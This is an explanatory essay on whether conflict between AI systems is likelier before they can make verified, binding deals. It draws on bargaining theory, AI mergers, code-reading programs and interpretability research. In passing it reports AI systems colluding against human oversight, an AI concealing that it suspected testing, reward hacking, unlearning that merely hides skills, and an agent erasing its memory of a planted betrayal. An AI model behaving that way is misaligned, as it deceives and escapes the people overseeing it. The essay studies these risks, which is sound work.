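# Whether the risk of conflict is greatest before AI systems become fully superintelligent

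## Why are superintelligent agents expected to settle rather than fight?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. If several such systems existed at once, with different goals or in the service of rival states, they might come into conflict over territory, energy or computing hardware. Some writers on AI still expect these systems to avoid war, because they would foresee the damage a war would do, work out who would win, and strike a deal that left both sides better off than fighting. Critics reply that this argument describes idealized agents, and that the world must first pass through a period in which AI systems are strong enough to fight but too limited to make such deals.

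When the danger peaks affects what people should do now. If it peaks early, before superintelligent negotiators exist, governments, companies and the flawed AI systems that advise them would have to handle it. If it peaks late, more depends on the values and bargaining habits that superintelligent systems start out with. The timing also affects how fast one should want AI to advance. A person who thinks the early period is the dangerous one has some reason to want to get through it quickly, but not if the next period is worse.

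### The puzzle of wasteful war

The expectation that superintelligent agents will settle rests on an idea from political science. Wars cost lives and money, and the parties know this before they start, so both sides would do better to agree at the outset on whatever division of territory or power the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called the recurrence of war despite its costs the central puzzle and asked what prevents the parties from finding such an agreement.

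His model has two parties, A and B, disputing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting. A therefore expects p − c_A from war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − c_A, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B, so both prefer any split between those two points to war.

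Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and the damage to each side would equal 0.15 of the prize. If the prize is worth 1, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both. An obvious choice is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which matches the odds and leaves each side 0.15 better off than war would. The width of the settlement range equals the total damage to both sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

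The costs of fighting in this model are relative to what is at stake. Two states with little to gain from beating each other therefore have high costs, even if neither expects much physical damage. A party that cares enormously about winning has low costs, so it would prefer a smaller range of settlements to fighting.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both parties know it exists even if they disagree about its value. Second, neither party likes gambling, so each finds half the prize for certain at least as good as an even chance at all of it. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the range. None of these assumptions requires goodwill or shared values, which is why the argument appeals to people who think about AI systems with alien goals. Two agents that care nothing for each other still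 have a reason not to destroy what they are fighting over.

### Why rational parties fight anyway

A war is a bargaining failure if some available agreement would have left every party better off. The absence of a world government does not explain such failures by itself, because it only means that nobody stops states from fighting, and they would still do better by agreeing. Fearon found two explanations that apply even to fully rational parties, and a third that he thought weaker.

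One is private information, meaning what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. In the example, B might have a secret weapon and put its own chance of winning at 0.8, while A, unaware of the weapon, still puts A's chance at 0.6. A will then accept no less than 0.45 and B no less than 0.65. Those demands add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole prize, so no split can meet both. B could tell A about the weapon, but A would have little reason to believe it, because B would gain by making the same claim without a weapon. Showing the weapon might let A prepare a defense. Lack of information therefore leads to war only when there is also an incentive to bluff or conceal.

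Perfectly rational parties can disagree about how a war would go only if they have private information, since two ideal reasoners with the same evidence should reach the same forecast. Real military staffs can study the same facts and still disagree, because wars are complicated. Fearon set this case aside as bounded rationality. It deserves more attention here, because AI systems that fall short of superintelligence may well disagree in the same way.

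The other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement that it will later be tempted to break. Both sides may know everything relevant and see the same range of good settlements, and still fight because neither can trust the other to honor a settlement once circumstances change. In a preventive war, for example, a party that expects to be weaker later attacks now because the rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

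The weaker explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He doubted that indivisibility often prevents a settlement, because parties can compensate each other, link one dispute to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are commitment problems. In the running example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 destroys nothing, and both sides prefer it to war beforehand. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while war is still worth 0.25 to it. The lottery therefore prevents war only if B can bind itself in advance to accept the result.

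Writers on AI have adopted and extended this list. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series of essays on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), added coordination failures. Suppose A irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 0.7 of the prize while B simultaneously commits to accepting no less than 0.5. Each demand falls inside the settlement range, but together they exceed the whole prize. These incompatible commitments differ from Fearon's causes in that a greater ability to commit does nothing to prevent them and can make them worse.

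### The case for peace among superintelligences

The optimistic argument takes Fearon's causes in turn and claims that superintelligent agents could remove them.

If two superintelligent agents can both forecast a war far better than any general staff, they will not disagree about the likely outcome merely because the problem is hard. Both might give one side a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting would then do great damage only to confirm what they already knew. Better forecasting therefore removes disagreements caused by bounded rationality, but not those caused by secrets, because even a perfect forecaster needs accurate information.

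For secrets, the argument relies on verifiable disclosure, which means revealing information in a form the other party can check. A human leader cannot let others inspect his mind to prove how much war he would tolerate, but an AI system consists of code and stored numbers that another system could in principle examine. Where such proof is possible, the incentive to hide information can disappear step by step. The strongest parties prove their strength so that others don't assume they are average. Others can then infer that any party that stays silent is not among the strongest, so the next strongest prove their strength too, and this continues until only the weakest have any reason to stay silent.

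Unraveling fails when disclosure is dangerous, as with the secret weapon. Clifton describes a way around this in which the two agents make copies of themselves, and the copies inspect one another and send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. Alternatively, B reveals its weapon only after A has bound itself not to exploit the knowledge, and the two then settle by a lottery that gives B the same chance of winning as the war would have. Clifton and a co-author showed that agents with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning a set of strategies that wastes nothing and that no agent can gain by abandoning alone. However, the agents may not find this equilibrium. The second method also requires A to be able to bind itself, so it solves the private information problem only if the commitment problem has been solved.

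Most of the argument therefore depends on binding deals. Human states keep treaties because breaking them would bring retaliation or disgrace, so a treaty weakens when those threats do. An AI system might make a more reliable commitment by rewriting its own code so that it no longer has a motive to break the agreement, or by handing its resources to a new system built to carry the agreement out. If the other side can check the change, the promise no longer depends on anyone's future incentives.

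### From "trade or merge?" to the value handshake

The most radical deal of this kind is a merger, in which a single agent replaces two, takes over their resources and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short post to the SL4 mailing list, reached the idea by comparing agents with companies. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Firms weigh these costs against each other, and many stay separate.

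Dai argued that the balance shifts for AI systems because two agents can design a third whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes. They then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new agent has no private interests, so the permanent agency costs disappear. The original agents need to verify its goal only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

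An invented example shows how two agents can both gain by merging instead of fighting. Red wants as many red paperclips as possible, and Blue wants as many blue ones. The north plant can make 10 red clips an hour or 4 blue ones, and the south plant can make 4 red or 10 blue. The winner of a war would take both plants and make 14 clips an hour in its own color. If Red has a 60% chance of winning and fighting loses each side the equivalent of 15% of the winner's output, war is worth an expected 6.3 clips an hour to Red and 3.5 to Blue. If they split each plant's time equally, each gets 7. Suppose they instead build a single agent that values each red clip at 0.6 and each blue clip at 0.4. An hour of the north plant is worth 6.0 to this agent if it makes red clips and 1.6 if it makes blue, while an hour of the south plant is worth 4.0 for blue and 2.4 for red. The agent therefore makes 10 red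 clips an hour in the north and 10 blue in the south, which gives both Red and Blue more than war or the equal split would.

Red and Blue could reach the same output by trading, with Red running the north plant and Blue the south, but each would then have to keep guarding its plant against the other. The merger removes that need. However, a weight in a utility function is not a share of the proceeds. At 0.75 for red, the merged agent would devote both plants to red, and Blue would get nothing. Dai found a related problem within two months, and *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes a pair of agents that would rationally refuse any merger of this form.

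More generally, a deal can offer more than just avoiding the losses from war, as long as the two sides' goals are not exact opposites. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute over wild nature between people who want to reduce animal suffering and people who want to leave ecosystems alone. A winner-takes-all contest gives each side an expected value of 50, while a compromise that uses only the least intrusive ways of reducing suffering gives each side a guaranteed 60.

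Dai concluded from this comparison that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, one agent in control of everything. Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party checking the rewriting. That process might stall when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that agents able to combine their goals in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

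The idea became more widely known as a "value handshake", a deal in which AI systems build or become an agent that serves both sets of goals instead of fighting. The LessWrong forum's entry *Values handshakes* reproduces the best-known version, from Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed*. An AI from Earth that wants paperclips meets an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. War could destroy either one and would divert resources to weapons. It could also leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, or drive the loser to a scorched-earth measure that ruins everything for both. If they agree that the odds of winning are 60 to 40, they can rewrite themselves as one agent that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in that proportion. Alexander preferred this to a treaty giving each side half the universe, because the joint agent could use each resource for the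 goal it suits best and would face outsiders as a single power.

*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, describes such a settlement at the end of this decade. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese superintelligences heavily arm their countries and then propose a deal, under which a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. According to an appendix, neither side would cheat partway through, because a country that defected when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure already running the new system, as well as all of its rival's. *AI 2027* concedes that nobody can build such a successor today and that doing so would become easy only once people know how to reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the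 scenario, grants that the two AIs would have an incentive to cooperate but mainly doubts that they could enforce and carry out the plan. In the story, both AIs have goals their makers did not intend, and although the deal keeps the peace between them, their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

### The claim that the danger comes first

The optimistic argument assumes that AI systems can forecast a war, open themselves to inspection, bind themselves, and design successors that both sides can trust. The opposing claim is that they may be able to start a ruinous war before they can do these things. Clifton's discussion of why peace might fail is the closest published version of this claim. Early systems might be capable of destructive conflict but unable to scrutinize an opponent's workings or design successors, and would then be little better than humans at solving problems of information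 and commitment. Even systems that could build more transparent successors might hold back, because building them would slow them down in a race.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* reaches a similar conclusion directly from Fearon's theory. It argues that both of his main causes of war, and commitment problems especially, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the lead-up to advanced AI. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 variation on the *AI 2027* story, depicts this sequence. Two AIs with goals their makers did not intend, one built in America and one in China, join forces early on. Before they reach any settlement with the AI that serves the United States, Iranian drones hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further American AI development. Once all three AIs agree, they need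 nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the treaty-enforcing system. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the treaty could collapse at any moment. The story is not evidence that events would go this way, but it illustrates a problem that the basic argument for merging omits, which is that AIs may want a binding deal before they have the hardware to enforce it.

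The transitional period begins when AI-equipped parties can start a catastrophic conflict, and it ends when all powerful parties can make verified, binding agreements. It is defined by these abilities because the argument depends on them, and the argument would hold equally if the period began in 2027 or in 2050. The period may not end exactly when superintelligence arrives. Two rivals might acquire good verification tools before then. Or one country might have a superintelligent system while its main adversary still relies on human generals and older software. The period would then continue, because it lasts until every powerful party can make and check binding promises.

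The definition also does not guarantee that the later world is safe. Agents that can bind themselves perfectly can still make incompatible commitments, and some might have goals, such as spite, that give them less to lose from war. Whether the transitional period is more dangerous is therefore still an empirical question.

Calling the period before superintelligence "more dangerous" can mean that it contains most of the probability of a catastrophic conflict, or most of the expected damage, which is the probability of a conflict multiplied by how much it would destroy. Both measures add up risk over a whole period, so a short transition could have the highest risk per year but only a small share of the total.

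The period when conflict is most likely may not be the period with the greatest expected damage, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of catastrophic conflict is 10 percent in the transitional period and 2 percent afterwards. Suppose also that an early war would destroy 5 percent of the future's potential value, and a late one, fought with far stronger weapons, would destroy 60 percent. Conflict is then five times as likely in the early period, but the expected damage is less than half as large, at 0.5 percent of the future's value against 1.2 percent. Now suppose the early war also led to lock-in, an early choice that later and more capable agents cannot reverse, and so reduced the future's value by 30 percent instead of 5. The expected damage from the early period would rise to 3 percent, and the risk would be greatest in that period by both measures.

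## What do merging and mutual inspection require of the agents?

To merge, two AI systems would have to agree on a design for the joint agent, build it where both can watch, transfer all their assets to it, and then shut themselves down. Combining two utility functions is easy on paper, but each of these steps requires a particular ability. If the agents lack it, the merger either fails or exposes one of them to betrayal.

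### The steps of a merger

The design requires goals that the agents can write down and separate from the rest of their minds. Red and Blue, the two paperclip makers from the earlier example, meet this requirement because each wants something that anyone can count. An agent that cares about healthy ecosystems might not have such a definite goal. If its judgment of what is healthy depends on everything else it knows, copying the goal into a new agent means copying most of its mind.

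Red and Blue must also agree on how much weight each goal gets. Any weight for red between about 0.29 and 0.71 leads the merged agent to use the two plants in the same way, so a small mistake does no harm. The range is this wide only because each plant is far better at one color. If both plants made the two colors equally well, the merged agent would make only red at a weight of 0.51 and only blue at 0.49. The weights also mean little until the two sides agree on a common scale. An agent that secretly multiplied all its own scores by ten before the merger would gain influence it had not bargained for, so each side needs some way to check where the other's scores come from. The original agents also need compatible beliefs about the world, because the merged agent will act on a single set of forecasts.

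Building the joint agent assumes that both sides can confirm it has the agreed goal and no hidden extras, such as an instruction to favor Red after ten years. If people or AIs wrote the agent line by line, watching them might be enough. But engineers make a neural network by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well. Observing every adjustment would help two rivals guard against tampering, but they could still not know what goal the network ended up with, so they could miss an honest mistake.

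For the transfer, the agents need assets that they can hand over completely. Factories and data centers are visible, but an agent may also have hidden assets, such as a stolen password or a secret way of disabling the other side's weapons. Handing assets over in small installments limits what either side can gain by stopping halfway, but it works badly for a single decisive weapon, because whoever gives it up first is exposed. Similarly, an original has not fully shut down if it has kept a spare copy on a forgotten server. An AI whose owners can overrule it may not be free to promise either the transfer or the shutdown.

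### Rational agents that refuse to merge

A merger can fail at the design stage even between honest agents that can read each other perfectly. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai imagines two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day, they can try combinations, and each attempt costs 1 dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of a dollar at 2 units. Each is 90 percent sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence.

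If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than the 2 it could get elsewhere. Suppose they merge into one agent whose beliefs are the average of theirs. That agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45, so trying one is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, and it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

A different average would not help. An attempt is worth making only if the guess is more than two-thirds likely to be right, and no agent with consistent beliefs can believe that of two rival guesses. Both AIs would accept a merged agent that tried both combinations, but that agent would be irrational by the standards of Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent has one set of probabilities and maximizes expected value. Dai concluded that AIs may not keep to those standards, which theorists developed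 for individuals and not for agents that represent groups.

The post's other example works even if the two AIs have the same beliefs. One AI gets 1 unit of value if at least 60 percent of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and nothing otherwise. The other has the same all-or-nothing goal for staples. A war could ruin both, and a half-and-half split would leave each short of 60 percent. An agent that maximized the sum of the two goals would pursue whichever had even a slightly better chance of success, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an agent that maximizes expected value never has reason to prefer a coin toss to the better of the two outcomes. The AIs could toss the coin themselves and then build an agent for the winner's goal, but they would again need a way to bind the loser to the result.

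A design more complicated than a weighted average might suit both sides in cases like these, but each side would have more to check.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a less drastic arrangement, both agents continue to exist and each can read the other's code before acting. Game theorists study this using the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who will never meet again simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

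In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium.

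Cooperation that depends on identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which a program defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an irrelevant comment in the code. Systems from rival laboratories would differ far more. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem by replacing the test for identical code with a test of behavior. Its programs search for a mathematical proof about what their opponent will do, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

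The simplest program of this kind, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. This looks circular when FairBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the problem. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that, by FairBot's definition, if P is provable, then P is true, because FairBot cooperates when it can prove P. Löb's theorem states that a formal system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both copies therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

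No real program can search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. It still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, and opponents cannot exploit it. However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents, but they still have to choose programs that cooperate.

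The classical theory also assumes that each program can inspect all of the other. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this by giving each program only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. An AI might have such partial knowledge if it could question its opponent, or if it knew that they came from the same family of models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. They treat this as a warning because they are concerned about AI systems colluding against human oversight. But the result also suggests that incomplete inspection has some value for two AIs trying to avoid a war.

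### Revealing a secret on conditions

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know all the payoffs, so it leaves out private information, one of Fearon's main causes of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to games with private information. In its main example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong and which of two places is its weak point. Inspectors sent to judge the army would also learn where the weak point is. Without knowing this, Country 1 won't attack either place, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one.

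Suppose Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that each side loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. A strong Country 2 will then accept no less than 0.45 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.15. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the army is strong. If it offers 0.45, Country 2 will always accept, and Country 1 keeps 0.55. If it offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when the army is weak and fights a war worth 0.25 to it when the army is strong, for an average of 0.73. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in five. A strong Country 2 could let inspectors in, but it could then expect an offer of only 0.45, which is no better than war, and Country 1 would know where to attack.

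In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side can commit to a device, such as a program, that reads the other side's device and then determines whether its own side reveals the secret and how it acts. Country 2's device could allow inspection only if Country 1's device guaranteed a fair share and ruled out an attack on the weak point. If Country 1 submitted anything else, Country 2 would reveal nothing and would punish Country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it.

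They also wrote a program that does this without requiring identical code. It simulates the other program, which may be simulating it in turn. To stop this from going on forever, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability at each level. An opponent can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1 percent, a player can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's largest payoff by departing from the equilibrium.

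The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure. It also assumes that both sides have the same priors, which excludes disagreements like the one over the safe. Even if all the assumptions hold, the parties must settle on one of many efficient outcomes, since devices that aim at different outcomes could punish each other.

In practice, a party must also show that the code it has shared really controls its behavior, and it must share that code without revealing the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and secrets in separate modules. Another option is the secure box in which copies of the agents inspect one another, which would erase its contents if a copy tried to leak anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealized standard and write that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the abilities it requires.

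### Minds made of neural networks

These schemes treat an agent as a program that another agent can read. A neural network's program is short and uninformative because it mostly describes how to multiply numbers. The network's behavior depends on billions of learned values. An agent can easily share both the program and the values, but the recipient may not understand them.

Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that superhuman systems built this way may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life. AI systems trained separately by different developers may have no such common ground, so people could be better than these systems at convincing each other of their honesty. Leskelä credits this point to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

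Ngo also doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions to merge. An advanced AI might behave as though it maximized one, but the function could be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the agents would not have to write it down, because they could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and build an agent that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to set the weights. If some AIs had goals too entangled to isolate, Dai saw no obvious reason why similarly intelligent AIs with separable goals would not outcompete them, since those AIs could merge and coordinate better.

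That reply makes sense for a long competition among many kinds of AI, but it is less reassuring about the first powerful systems, which will have whatever structure their training gave them. Leskelä similarly expects early systems to be poor at making commitments and their redesigned successors to be better.

Even a perfectly readable agent could have prepared a betrayal, because, as Leskelä points out, it might secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent. For example, Red could program a remote factory to start producing weapons in five years and then erase its own memory of doing so. Blue would then examine Red's mind and find a sincere wish for peace. To rule this out, Blue would have to inspect everything Red might have altered, which is a much larger task than reading one mind.

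Leskelä also surveys ways to commit that depend less on the rivals' ability to understand each other. Several AIs could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, whose only task would be to judge whether promises are sincere. But greater intelligence might not be enough. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, yet after years of work they still could not explain most of what a small worm's 302 neurons do. An arbitrator would also take substantial resources, and the AIs would build it only if they expected the resulting agreements to be worth more. AIs could also rely on a chain of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and C trusts B because they have a long history together, then A and C can make a deal through B. It is partly luck whether such a chain connects the most dangerous rivals.

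Simple automatic devices are easier to verify than minds. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger, so that it could retaliate with little human involvement. Such a device can carry out a threat, but it cannot represent the terms of a complicated agreement, and it may respond badly to events its builders did not foresee. Unusual weather has contributed to nuclear weapons nearly being launched by mistake.

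A party can also appoint a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. A company might discourage a competitor from entering its market by hiring a manager whose job is to keep the company in business, not to maximize its profits. With AI delegates, the other side would still have to verify those incentives, so opacity would remain a problem. A good reputation may be worth protecting while the parties expect to deal with each other again, but it offers less protection when one side could eliminate the other, because the winner would have fewer future partners whose trust it needed.

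The target of a threat has no reason to take part in a demanding process that would prove the threat sincere, whereas both sides of a useful trade have a reason to help with such a process. Leskelä therefore thinks that advanced verification methods would favor cooperation over extortion, but makes an exception for simple devices, which suit destructive threats well. If these devices become available before the advanced methods, AI systems could make credible threats while still unable to make credible treaties.

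### How far interpretability has come

Two leading groups have turned away from the most ambitious aim of interpretability research, which is to fully understand what happens inside neural networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to concentrate on full understanding but now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

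One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may be losing an easier way to monitor their models, which is to read the reasoning the models write out as they work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rival that reads an AI's written reasoning might therefore learn less about newer systems, unless it can also examine their internal activity.

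Tools for examining that activity have improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words. They trained a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone, and rewarded both copies when the reconstruction was accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI auditors with the tool also did better than baseline methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

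The method doesn't give rivals direct proof of what a system is thinking. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows in advance what thoughts the numbers encode, so accurate reconstruction serves as a substitute. The inspector would also need access to the other system's internal activity, and probably a copy of the system, which its owner would be reluctant to give an enemy.

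Other tools have more specific targets. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved method for finding the intermediate concepts that a model uses as it reasons. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small detectors attached to a model's internal activity, that can detect when the model is cheating to get a high score. A detector for one known kind of misconduct is useful to a developer, but a treaty partner would want to rule out kinds of betrayal that nobody has yet seen.

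Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* takes a much more optimistic view, arguing that neural networks were never as tangled as researchers believed. It reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that sorted the responses of individual neurons by what they do. Roughly 90 percent of the responses had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in the models of that time. Cammarata presents the account as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the comparison with human brains is too pessimistic. Still, knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing what the whole network would do in an unfamiliar crisis. And in a network with a million such responses, 3 percent would leave 30,000 unexplained, which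 may be enough to hide something important.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested several uses of readable neurons. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons they selected generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An AI that agreed to disarm by giving up a dangerous skill might therefore pass a test of its behavior while keeping the skill, though the neurons did help reveal hidden knowledge in the models tested.

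Inspection can support a merger without being perfect. In the paperclip example, an honest merger gives Red and Blue 10 clips an hour each. Suppose that a cheater who escapes detection takes both plants and makes 14, while a cheater who gets caught faces war, which is worth 6.3 to Red and 3.5 to Blue. Blue then does better by staying honest if the chance of getting caught is above about 38 percent. For Red, which would do better in a war than Blue, the chance must be above about 52 percent. A method that caught 60 percent of attempts would deter both, provided that it rarely raised false alarms and that both sides knew how well it worked. Rivals can't get that figure from the audits of Claude and of deliberately misaligned models, because the researchers had access to the models' internals and faced no opponent that had studied their tools and prepared to defeat them.

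## Why might AI systems be able to fight before they can make binding agreements?

Starting a war takes fewer abilities than preventing one. One side can attack alone, with existing weapons and without knowing what its enemy is thinking, but a binding agreement requires each side to be able to check what the other has promised. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives two reasons why AI systems might for some time be able to fight but unable to make such agreements. Early systems might lack the necessary abilities, or they might be able to develop them but not have the time.

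### Destructive ability first

The argument about missing abilities assumes a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually and several systems of similar strength exist at once. Early systems might be unable to design successors or read an opponent. Clifton suggests they might also be unable to examine their own thinking well enough to anticipate conflicts. Suppose the AI that runs a country's cyber defenses answers every intrusion with a slightly larger one. This works well against criminals, but if a rival country's AI follows the same rule, one accidental intrusion starts a series of growing attacks. An AI that could examine its own rule might foresee this and propose a limit in advance.

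Clifton claims only that early systems would be in trouble if they could fight before they could make binding agreements, not that the abilities must arrive in this order. But there are some reasons to expect that they will. Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI could help start a catastrophic war without inventing anything. It would only need a role in which its advice or mistakes mattered. The ability to design successors might also arrive early, because developers want AI that can do AI research. But an AI that can help train a stronger successor may still be unable to show a rival that successor's goals, which a binding deal requires.

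Leskelä also expects early systems to be poor at making commitments, because current methods produce capable AI systems without much insight into how they think. The systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to understand, expecting to benefit from the deals this would allow. The prediction about early systems would be wrong if designs that are easy to understand were as capable as opaque ones from the start. Some interpretability researchers argue that many different models can perform a given task, so at least some of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence, especially when systems are competing and need to use computing power efficiently.

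### The cost of stopping to become transparent

Clifton's other argument is about AI systems that could build transparent successors but might fall behind their rivals while they did so.

Suppose two equally strong rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.15. Each can either build a transparent successor or keep pace in developing weapons and more capable AI. If both build, they can verify a deal and split the prize, so each gets 0.50. Otherwise, there is a 40 percent chance that negotiations fail and they fight, which lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.06 (0.4 × 0.15). Each therefore expects 0.44 if both keep pace. If only one builds, it falls behind, and its chance of winning a war drops from 50 to 20 percent. Any settlement will reflect the new odds, so the builder expects 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14 and its rival expects 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.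 In this table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B builds | B keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.14, 0.74 |
| **A keeps pace** | 0.74, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.44 |

Each side does better by keeping pace, whatever the other does, so both get 0.44 when they could have had 0.50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises even though both sides know how to make themselves transparent.

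The trap depends on how much the delay shifts the odds. Each side gains only 0.06 from mutual transparency, so racing ahead of a rival that builds is worthwhile whenever it improves the racer's odds by more than 6 percentage points. If better tools shortened the delay so that it shifted the odds by only 3 points, racing ahead of a builder would yield 0.47, less than the 0.50 from building too. Both sides would then build if each trusted the other to do so. But a side that expected its rival to race would still race, because building alone would give it 0.41 instead of 0.44.

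A more destructive war also makes transparency more attractive. Even with the original 30-point shift, two sides that trusted each other to build would both do so if the damage to each side from a war would exceed 0.75 of the prize's value. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, so nuclear powers that understand the danger should be less tempted to race than the table suggests.

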